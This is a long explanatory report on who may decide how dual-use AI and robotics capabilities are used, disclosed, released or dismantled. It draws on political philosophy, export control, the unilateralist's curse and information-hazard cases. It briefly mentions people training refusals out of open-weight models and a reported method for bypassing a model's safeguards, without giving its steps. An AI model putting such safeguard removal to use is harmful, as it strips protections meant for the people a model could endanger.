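# Who decides how a dual-use AI or robotics capability is used, disclosed, released or dismantled

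## What a dual-use capability is, and the decisions it forces

A dual-use capability is one that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A technique for altering viruses may help one laboratory make a vaccine and another make a weapon. An AI model that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to the people who maintain the software. Whoever holds such a capability must decide who may use it, whom to tell about it, who gets a copy and whether to dismantle it. People have disputed these decisions for decades in biology, nuclear technology and software security. In 2026 the disputes extend to the most capable AI models, and governments, companies, investors and scientists all claim some right to decide.

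### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The older meaning comes from export control. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the country's export regulations (EAR), applies the term to items that have civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. *Dual-use export controls*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the European Union's 2021 regulation, gives a plainer test, under which goods, software and technology are dual-use if they have both civil and military purposes. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) traced the term to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction that already treated the idea as familiar.

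The newer meaning comes from biology and sets benefit against harm. In a 2018 letter printed in *Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Pennsylvania ethics professor dates it to the period after 2001, when Australian researchers had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. In 2004 the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial life-science research whose results someone could misuse (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015, *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*).

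Many examples fit both meanings, which makes the two easy to confuse, but some fit only one. The mousepox work is the letter's example of research with an obvious malign use but a doubtful military one, because a highly lethal virus is very hard to control once released and would be an unpredictable weapon for an army. That might not deter a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens give the opposite example of a brain scanner, built with quantum technology, that assesses soldiers for brain damage after a blast. Its purpose is military, but it is hard to see whom it harms.

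Miller (2018), in *Concept of Dual Use*, prefers to define dual use by benefit and harm rather than by civil and military use, largely because gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, can raise the same problem without any weapon or military purpose. Decisions about who should hold an AI model or a robot also depend on benefit and harm, so this report uses that wider definition. The civil-and-military definition still matters wherever an export law applies.

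The wider meaning is too broad, because almost anything can do harm. Miller gives the example of a brick used to hit someone on the head, and he limits his own definition to weapons or large-scale harm. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, proposes that classification should depend on whether there are people able and willing to put a thing to bad ends, rather than on the mere possibility. Neither limit has made the category precise in practice. Imperiale and Casadevall judged in 2015 that the label had failed to identify which research needs extra scrutiny. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the label cannot guide a moral judgement at all, because it describes possible applications and leaves out the users, the purpose and the setting. That seems right, so calling a capability dual-use only raises the question of what to do with it.

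The label also doesn't indicate how large a capability's effects are. Writers on AI use the word "transformative" for the largest effects, those that change how nearly everyone lives and works. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines it as precipitating a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The transition need not be a good one. The organisation complains that most readers take the word to mean something much smaller, so it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

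### The object, the knowledge and the capability

A decision about a dual-use technology may concern an object (such as a robot or a file), the knowledge someone would need to rebuild it, or the capability, meaning what the object enables its holder to do. Forge makes a similar distinction when he says that research, technologies and artefacts can all be dual-use.

The most important part of an AI model is its weights, the very long series of numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a typed question. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that training sets the weights by putting the model through numerous examples until its outputs serve the objective the developers chose. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough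 computing power can run the model. Making another copy costs almost nothing, whereas making another robot requires parts and a factory.

The knowledge is everything that went into making the file: the training data, the code, the model's design, the training procedure and what the engineers learned from failed attempts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines capability as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights may then train the refusals away. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined dual-use foundation models, in a passage NTIA reproduces, to include models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had shipped them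 with safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the reasoning still holds. Once other people have a model's weights, its capabilities include what it can do after they alter it.

People can get the object, the capability or the knowledge without getting all three. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually withholds the training code and data, so the public gets the object and the capability but only part of the knowledge. Customers of an online service get only the capability. A detailed scientific paper provides much of the knowledge, but a reader who wanted to act on it would still have to pay for the training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a robot's controlling software runs on the maker's servers, the buyer owns the machine, but it can do skilled work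 only while the maker keeps the connection open.

### Four decisions, and how far anyone can undo them

*Use* is the decision about who may apply the capability and for what purpose. *Disclosure* means telling others that a capability exists, how it works or what it has found, without necessarily letting them use it. *Release* means letting people outside the project use the capability, or giving them a copy of it. It ranges from a hosted service, which the developer operates and can monitor, to open weights, which anyone may download. *Dismantling* means destroying or disabling the capability so that its holder can no longer use it.

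A holder can make these decisions separately. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced two models with strong cybersecurity abilities, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes Fable as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos, and Mythos as a model with restricted access. Anthropic had publicly disclosed that Mythos existed but let few people use it.

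The decisions differ most in how reversible they are. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to undo and splits release into its two extreme forms.

| Decision | Who gains or loses what | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use within the project | The project gains the work done | Yes, by stopping; the effects of past use remain |
| Release through a hosted service | Outsiders gain the capability | Yes, by closing access; users keep what they have already obtained |
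| Dismantling | The holder loses the object and the capability | Only by rebuilding, which takes knowledge, money and time |
| Disclosure | Outsiders gain knowledge | No; the holder can only withhold further detail |
| Release of open weights | Outsiders gain the object and the capability | No |

The steps are not ordered by how much damage they may do. A project can stop using a weapon, but it cannot undo the deaths the weapon has already caused.

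Anthropic's two models also show that the host of a closed model can withdraw or repair it for every user, though bluntly. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, with a new filter against a method of bypassing its safeguards that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. Anthropic says the filter stops that method more than 99% of the time, though it may also flag more harmless programming requests than before.

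A developer that withdraws hosted access cannot take back the text, code or designs that users have already obtained, or switch off any model that a competitor has trained to imitate the outputs, a process called distillation. Anyone who stole the weights could also run the model themselves, and the developer could not stop them by withdrawing access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025, but it expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

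A developer that has published a model's weights has no equivalent of Anthropic's suspension. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which hinders casual users but does not affect copies that people have already stored or passed on. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so there was no central site to ask to remove it. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important.

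A disclosed fact is just as permanent, because nobody can make it secret again. Disclosure stands above open weights in the table only because the recipients usually have work left to do, since a rival that learns how a model was trained must still train one. Sometimes little work remains, and a person who learns of an unrepaired flaw in a widely used program may be able to exploit it the same day. Even the news that a method works helps a rival, because it no longer has to fear that money spent on the method will be wasted.

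Dismantling is harder to classify as reversible or permanent. Deleting every copy of the weights permanently removes that model, but people who remember how they made it can make another. For the holder, deletion is therefore closer to an expensive delay unless the knowledge is lost too.

A decision not to act can mostly be reversed later, but a project cannot make published information secret again. This is a reason to delay the lower steps in the table, but a limited one, because people who would have benefited go without in the meantime and withholding stops working once others catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones.

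### Why owners disagree in a mixed project

A mixed project gets its money, staff or purposes partly from a state and partly from private investors. Such projects are common in quantum technology. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens report that DARPA, the US defence research agency, has committed $1 billion to a programme for testing quantum computing hardware, and that the programme funds most of the leading quantum computing companies.

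The parties to a mixed project want different things from the same capability. A defence ministry wants security, which usually means using the capability itself and keeping it from hostile states. Investors want revenue, preferably from customers in many countries. Researchers want to publish, both for their careers and so that other scientists can check the work. The ministry may also want to share the capability with an ally that the investors regard as a competitor's home market, or refuse it to a country where they have already found buyers. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens expect state interest in quantum computing to affect who funds the work, whom laboratories hire, how much outside investment comes in, and whether and where researchers can publish. Some scientists object to military use altogether, including the signatories of a manifesto by a group called Disarm Quantum, which rejects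 any military application of their research.

Public and private owners may agree on one decision and disagree on another. A ministry and an investor may both want to keep a training method secret, one from foreign armies and the other from competitors, and so side together against their own researchers. They may then disagree about a sale abroad. State funding also brings oversight and reporting duties. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens consider these an advantage because they give a government a way to insist on responsible development. They think governments have fewer ways to do this with AI than with quantum technology. An AI project partly funded by a ministry may be an exception.

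### An invented case: the robot controller

In this invented case, a company gets half its funding from a defence ministry and half from private investors. It has trained a controller, an AI model that directs a robot's movements. With this controller, inexpensive robots can do most skilled manual work, including in arms production. Some of the company's engineers are foreign nationals. A rival is about a year behind.

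The objects in this case are the controller's weights and the robots that run on them. The knowledge is held in the company's data and code and by its engineers, some of whom are foreign nationals. The capability is skilled manual labour at low cost, and it is dual-use in both senses, since the same robots could assemble hospital equipment or artillery shells. The company has not yet decided who may use the controller, whom to tell about it, or whether to release or dismantle it.

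## Who can claim the right to decide

In the robot case, the ministry, the investors and the engineers can each claim the right to decide. So can the factories that would run the robots and the people the shells might be fired at. Their arguments are easier to compare if we separate three things a decision-maker may have. Legal authority is power that the law recognises, such as an owner's power to sell or a minister's power to ban an export. Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over other people. Competence is the ability to judge a decision's consequences.

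Legitimacy is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two uses of the word. The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if the people under it believed in its authority. Many philosophers instead treat legitimacy as a standard that a regime can fail even while everyone obeys it. The second sense matters more in a dispute about who ought to decide, since people can believe in an authority that has no right to rule them. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, asks that those with power use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures and be the right people to hold it.

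A party can have legal authority, competence or legitimacy without the other two. An investor who buys a controlling stake in the robot company gains legal authority without understanding the controller or having any standing among the people it might endanger. An engineer who helped train the controller and then resigned has only competence. Legitimacy alone is rarer, but *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that comes close. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. These people had some claim to speak for a public, but no legal power over Anthropic and no special technical knowledge.

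### The owner

1. Whoever makes a thing may decide what happens to it.
2. Whoever must pay for the damage has good reason to decide carefully.
3. The developer made the capability and must pay for any damage it does.
4. So the developer should decide.

The third premise fails for the largest harms. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this protection on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a firm does to others. That assumption can hold for an explosion at a chemical plant, but nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that destroys a society. The company itself also depends on the state. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), states create corporations and may dissolve them at their discretion.

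The owner can reply that liability still works for harms a firm can afford to compensate, such as a robot wrecking a customer's workshop. The first premise also supports a right to refuse, even if the third fails. A company that declines to sell may deprive people of a benefit, but it doesn't expose them to a new danger. Owners therefore have a better claim to withhold a capability than to release it.

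In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to give its Mythos Preview model only to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* considers the choice reasonable but objects that no regulator could have required it and no government could have stopped a wider release. The second objection needs qualifying since the export controls of June. Even so, Anthropic had the legal authority and competence to decide without much legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a company can improve its procedures and still have no credible link to a political community. Lazar's earlier paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), allows that users' consent to a company's terms may count for something, but a hospital patient whose records depend on flawed software has never agreed to Anthropic's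 terms.

### The state

1. Some decisions about a capability affect the security of a whole population.
2. The final word on those decisions should go to someone that population can hold to account.
3. Citizens can vote out a government but not a company.
4. So the state should decide.

An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argues that elected leaders, unlike private military contractors, answer to voters for the use of force. It adds that the makers of radar, jet engines and GPS never got a veto over how the armed forces used those technologies. The argument goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a sovereign's authority is legitimate as long as it protects the citizens.

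However, voters can punish only what they can see, which weakens the third premise. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the US executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute to limit it and without publishing its reasons. A government may also keep its use of a capability secret. The danger may also fall on people abroad, who can't vote in that government's elections.

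Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, suggest that the public should pass laws against military uses of AI it finds unacceptable, and strengthen procurement law if it dislikes how the government pressures suppliers. They don't trust either the Pentagon or Anthropic to act in the public's interest. Their argument supports a narrower claim for the state, which has the right to decide when it acts under published laws that courts can enforce, but not merely because an official cites security. This depends on the legislature passing such laws, and Just Security reports that bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in Congress.

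### The experts

1. There are better and worse answers to whether a capability is too dangerous to use or release.
2. Specialists are more likely than other people to find the better answer.
3. The people most likely to find the better answer should decide.
4. So the experts should decide.

The political philosopher David Estlund rejects this argument but grants that if some people know what a society ought to do, that seems a strong reason to give them the power to do it. Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, also appears to support the experts' claim. Raz holds that one person normally has authority over another if, by following the first person's directions, the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them than by working things out alone. A patient who follows a pharmacist's instructions is an example.

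Estlund denies the third premise. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a post from a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund thinks that even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, it would not follow that they may rule everyone else, and that the same is true of economists. He accepts expertise as a basis for authority only when a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to it. Caplan replied on Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government.

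Mulligan may be right about Estlund's test, but experts still have to show that outsiders can identify them. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with diverse views, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to follow different ones, so no expert gets general authority. The second premise is also narrower than it seems, because a roboticist can estimate how often the controller will drop a shell but has no special insight into whether to arm an ally. The 2023 experiment with a thousand Americans gives some evidence that lay people can contribute to the moral questions. Abiri reports that the model trained on their principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. But this was a single experiment, and it did not test judgements about catastrophic risk.

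The experts have a stronger claim to settle the facts that someone else uses to decide. A ministry that ignores a finding that the controller is unreliable has the legal authority to decide, but is choosing to do so without the relevant expertise.

### The people who would bear the harm

1. People should be able to influence decisions that affect their interests.
2. The harm from a dual-use capability may fall on people who neither own it nor vote for the government that controls it.
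3. So those people should have a say.

The first premise is called the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all alike must be approved by all. They illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but foreigners have no vote in US elections. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied the principle to governments, thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion. He also worried that it might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections.

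It is also hard to know whom a decision will affect before anyone has made it. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) explains an argument by Robert Goodin that starts with a choice between acting and doing nothing. Suppose that acting would affect only Ann, and doing nothing would affect only Ben. If only actual effects counted, who had the right to decide would depend on what was decided. Goodin therefore includes everyone the decision could possibly affect. The same reasoning applies to a dual-use laboratory technique, since releasing it may harm the victims of an attack and withholding it may harm patients. But a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always have gone to another, so nearly everyone has a possible interest in nearly every decision. Goodin accepts that, in principle, this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually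 everywhere in the world".

Lagerspetz replies that a principle with this result can't draw boundaries between groups of voters, which is what people wanted it for. He adds that if a decision matters greatly to a thousand people and hardly at all to a million others, equal votes let the million outvote the thousand. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine giving people more votes the more a decision affects them. That would help the thousand only if everyone agreed on how to measure the effects, and the parties often disagree about how large the danger is.

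Defenders can keep the principle without insisting on a vote. Fung and Gray point out that influence can also mean a right to speak, or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. They also cite the philosopher Anna Stilz's warning that a vote is poor protection for a minority that will always lose, which may need enforceable rights instead. Some theorists prefer to give the vote to everyone subject to a law, whether or not it affects them much. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find problems even in the best version of that rule. The rule would also exclude foreigners who might suffer an attack without ever being subject to the attacker's laws.

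### The deployer

1. Whether a particular use is acceptable depends on where, when and for whom it happens.
2. The deployer, the organisation that puts the capability to work, knows those facts and answers for the result.
3. So the deployer should decide on each use.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, defends a version of this argument against the claims of AI developers ("providers"). He compares two forms of control. In one, the provider has special authority because it sees a model's dangers first. In the other, the organisation using the model makes the final decision on each consequential action. One example is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) sending a sensitive file to an outside firm. The provider can block obviously unsafe transfers, but it doesn't know whether the client has approved that firm or whether the account is personal. Wang makes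 similar points about changes to live computer systems and emergency grants of access.

He also reviews official guidance and rules from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. None gives providers sole final authority over what businesses do with their models, though the EU gives them the most responsibility. When he rates the two approaches on six criteria, the provider does better only at spotting dangerous capabilities early. He concedes that providers may decide whether to release a dangerous model at all, and may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment. His argument is therefore about everyday business uses, and it is weakest where one supplier runs nearly everything or the actions carry little risk.

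The paper does not show that deployers make safer decisions. Wang compares documents and gives his own ratings, without measuring what happened in organisations that used either model. A guideline telling deployers to supervise an AI system does not by itself entitle them to overrule its maker. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Giving them more control could fix this mismatch, but so could making them less accountable. Wang recommends a particular scheme for recording and approving AI actions, and acknowledges that his closeness to it may bias his reading.

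The second premise is also doubtful outside ordinary business. A bank that sends a payment to the wrong account must cover the loss, but an army that sends a robot to the wrong house does not suffer the harm done to the people inside. Courts and regulators could make the deployer answer to those people, but only where victims can reach a court that has power over it, which is least likely in a foreign war.

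### A company that refuses its own government

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of citizens. Wiblin argues against the charge that it is undemocratic for a company to refuse its elected government in this way.

As the model's owner, the company can claim the right to withhold it as long as no law compels the company to supply it. Its refusal may not stop the government. Schneier and Sanders note that the department has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so the company is withholding its own product, not vetoing a policy. The state has a stronger claim if it publicly uses a law to overrule the company. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* considers the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private production. Forcing unwilling scientists to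 build a surveillance system would make the government look authoritarian, and the blog regards that political damage as the system working as intended.

The experts' claim supports the refusal on autonomous weapons better than the refusal on surveillance. The developer is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable enough to fire weapons without human control, but its engineers have no special standing on how closely a state may watch its citizens. Both uses affect people who never chose the company to represent them, although the citizens under surveillance can vote in the state's elections and foreigners in range of the weapons cannot. The military can make the deployer's claim because it knows the circumstances of each operation, but Wang's concession about release leaves the company some room to withhold the model.

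Abiri thinks the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on the "moral fortitude of a single CEO". That is a good reason to want a law, but it doesn't settle what the chief executive should do before one exists. Until then, the company can defend its refusal as a decision about its own work, but it has a much weaker case for claiming to act on the public's behalf.

### A government that seizes what its citizens would not want it to have

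A government could take over a surveillance model that most of its citizens would not want it to have, whether by emergency order, by nationalising the company or through the terms of a contract. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that planned US procurement rules would require AI suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Some people also support seizure for public-spirited reasons. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriating AI companies, partly because he thinks they are embedding themselves in the security state.

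The government may have full legal authority, but its accountability to voters, which supported its claim to decide, is now in doubt. Voters can't object to what it does in secret, and even if it acts openly, it may have used the model against its opponents before they can remove it at the next election. Thomas Hobbes would consider its authority legitimate as long as it protects the citizens. John Locke would ask whether they had consented and whether the government had exceeded the limits that natural law places on it.

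The owner's claim counts against the seizure only until it happens, because a state that nationalises the company becomes the owner and can then make the claim itself. The government can also make the deployer's claim once its officials are running the model and know how they use it. Both arguments assume that whoever holds the capability acquired it rightly, so neither shows whether the seizure was justified. Ownership can shift without a seizure too. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government now holds shares, and describes these stakes as bids for control.

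If the engineers resign, the government keeps the model file and the capability but loses their knowledge, so it may not be able to tell when the model's results are wrong. Their resignation may slow the project, but it gives them no right to decide for the country.

The citizens have the best claim here, since they are subject to the government's laws and would be the ones under surveillance. But a majority might support the seizure if it expected only a minority to be watched. That minority would need a right that the majority could not vote away.

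## When one party can act for everyone

A party with a good claim to decide has little control if someone else can act first. In the robot case, the ministry and the investors might spend a year agreeing to keep the controller's weights secret, and one engineer could still publish them in an afternoon. That engineer may mean well, believing that cheap labour for everyone outweighs the military danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone, someone will act too often, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

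### How the curse works

One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Rabbits became the country's most reviled pest. No matter how many other landowners thought introducing rabbits was a bad idea, their restraint could not prevent it once Austin disagreed.

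In the model behind the curse, several parties consider the same act, which has a true value V for the common good. V is positive if the act would do more good than harm, and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V, so each party estimates it and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, which is as likely to be negative as positive and is independent of the other parties' errors.

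Suppose that V is −1, so the act is harmful, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A party acts wrongly only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five parties, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 58%. With ten parties, it is about 82%. In general, if each of N parties independently acts wrongly with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

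The highest estimate decides whether anyone acts, and it tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows, even if no party becomes more reckless. The average of many independent estimates, by contrast, tends towards the truth. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Bostrom and colleagues add that the curse also affects acts that people can undo, though more mildly, since somebody must notice the mistake and spend resources to correct it.

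### When one party can refuse for everyone

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because one mistaken party can block a good act. Suppose V is +1, so the act is good, and each of five parties can block it. Each blocks it if its own estimate is below zero, which again happens about 16% of the time, so at least one party blocks it about 58% of the time. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have this power. Many of their vetoes reflect national interest, but some may reflect an honest estimate that a resolution would do harm. The United States said it vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements because the resolution would impede peace talks.

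The table gives the chance of each kind of mistake under four rules for five parties.

| Rule | Harmful act (V = −1) goes ahead | Good act (V = +1) doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named party decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Any one party may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Economists had already found this trade-off inside firms. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) compares an organisation where either of two reviewers can approve a project with one where both must. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Which rule does better depends on how common good projects are, how much they gain, and how much bad ones lose.

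Whether each party should have a veto over the use of a dual-use capability depends on how much worse a wrongful act is than a missed opportunity. If good and harmful acts are equally common and each party judges correctly 84% of the time, giving each of five parties a veto works better than a majority vote only when a wrongful act is more than about 18 times as bad as a missed opportunity. Publishing a method for making a pandemic virus could easily be that harmful, but selling robots to a hospital probably would not be.

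### What one party can do to disclosure, release and dismantling

Disclosure fits the original unilateralist's curse most closely, because anyone who knows a secret can tell it. If twenty engineers know how the company trained the controller, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is about 97%. Contracts and the threat of prosecution should make each engineer far less likely to talk, but even at 1% each the chance is about 18%. Outsiders may also work out a secret and disclose it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

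Only someone with a copy of an AI model's weights can release them, so a project can reduce the danger by limiting who has a copy. It has less control over other developers with similar models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

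A hosted service is closer to the veto case. Many parties must cooperate to run one, and any one of several may be able to stop it, as the US government did with Anthropic's two models in June 2026.

A capability may be too easy to destroy while one project holds it and very hard to remove once it has spread. If there is only one copy of the controller, anyone with access can delete it against everyone else's wishes. If five parties each have a copy, the capability disappears only when all five delete theirs, so each has a veto. Even if dismantling would be good, with a value of +1, at least one party wrongly keeps its copy about 58% of the time and can then supply the other four again.

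The parties could sign an agreement to withhold or dismantle the capability. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that an agreement between sovereign parties almost always needs every signature to begin but lets any party leave, as the Paris climate agreement does. Any party can therefore block the agreement, or abandon it later unless a court or a financial penalty holds them to it.

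### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for cases where any one of several parties can act or block alone. Under this principle, a party that cares about the common good should become less likely to use that power, by just enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would be expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. They suggest three ways to do this.

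The parties can share their evidence and estimates. In the example with V at −1, five parties that acted only if the average of their estimates was above zero would act wrongly about 1% of the time, which is better than the majority vote. But people who share everything they know may still disagree, and they may not know who else is in a position to act. Sharing can also be the act in dispute, since a scientist can't ask strangers whether to publish a secret without telling them something about it.

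A party that can't consult the others can still correct its own estimate by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, since its choice makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious this should make each party when good and harmful acts are equally likely beforehand. If there are two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. With four parties following this rule, an act worth −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of about 50%, but an act worth +1 fails to happen about 6% of the time.

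Whether people make this correction is uncertain. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 laboratory experiment by Holt and Sherman in which buyers bid 3.78 on average when a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3. When the set-up did not call for the correction, they bid 2.03 on average, and a rational buyer would have bid 2. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites more encouraging evidence from US federal auctions, where firms bid much as the theory recommends.

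Even perfect reasoning prevents fewer mistakes than a majority vote. The post considers 15 people who must each decide whether to write a possibly dangerous paper, and whose private judgement is right 75% of the time. If everyone else would write the paper whenever it seemed good, the absence of a paper would be strong evidence against writing it, so nobody should. But if everyone reasons that way, the absence of a paper is no longer evidence, and each person should trust their own judgement again. The solution is for each person who favours the paper to write it with a probability of about 15%. On the post's formula, a harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their first impression and less than 2% if they take a majority vote.

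The third way is for people to keep their own beliefs but defer to others on whether to act: "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, but it would ignore everyone else's judgement and the group would be unlikely to accept it. Following existing laws or customs is more practical where they prevent solo action. Otherwise the group can hold a vote or create a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused work on recombinant DNA until a conference could discuss its safety. Someone who can't arrange a vote can imagine one and act only if a majority would probably agree.

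But someone must decide who gets to vote. Counting only those who can act excludes people who gave up the capability, or never built it, because they thought it dangerous, so the vote favours those who are optimistic about it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the act would affect, which raises the difficulties of the all-affected principle again. They see a case for excluding any party that intends to go ahead regardless of the result.

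*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to withhold hazardous AI research. Committee members would describe who could misuse the result, how much harm they might do and whether partial disclosure would be enough. They would sign a public notice of any restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Setting that date or condition matters most for the veto problem, because it prevents a mistaken refusal from becoming permanent by default.

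### Information hazards in biotechnology

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Biologists face the unilateralist's curse because a single laboratory can often produce and publish hazardous information. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) gives the example of horsepox, a virus that David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built in 2016 from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial firm. Horsepox does not cause disease in humans, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the published method would help someone make smallpox. Lewis asks what happens if one scientist in 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone. If 100 scientists each had an independent 1% chance of misjudging such a project and going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

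Two leading journals rejected the project's paper before PLOS ONE published it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Their reasons may have had nothing to do with danger, but an author who can keep submitting needs only one journal to accept. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* warns that preprints, which scientists post online before journal review, remove even that check.

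Better sharing might have prevented the experiment without anyone having to defer. The drug company Tonix backed the work, and its head, Lederman, told NPR he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known a natural sample was available. The US Centers for Disease Control had one, and according to KPBS (2018), Evans had tracked it down in 2014.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, blames incentives that lead scientists to hide their plans so that rivals can't publish first. They therefore get no advice until the work is finished. He recommends that experts review risky plans in confidence before an experiment begins. Such reviewers could have suggested that the horsepox researchers assemble a virus of similar size that has no especially deadly relative. Esvelt and his colleagues had consulted experts from several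 fields before publishing a method for spreading engineered genes through wild populations.

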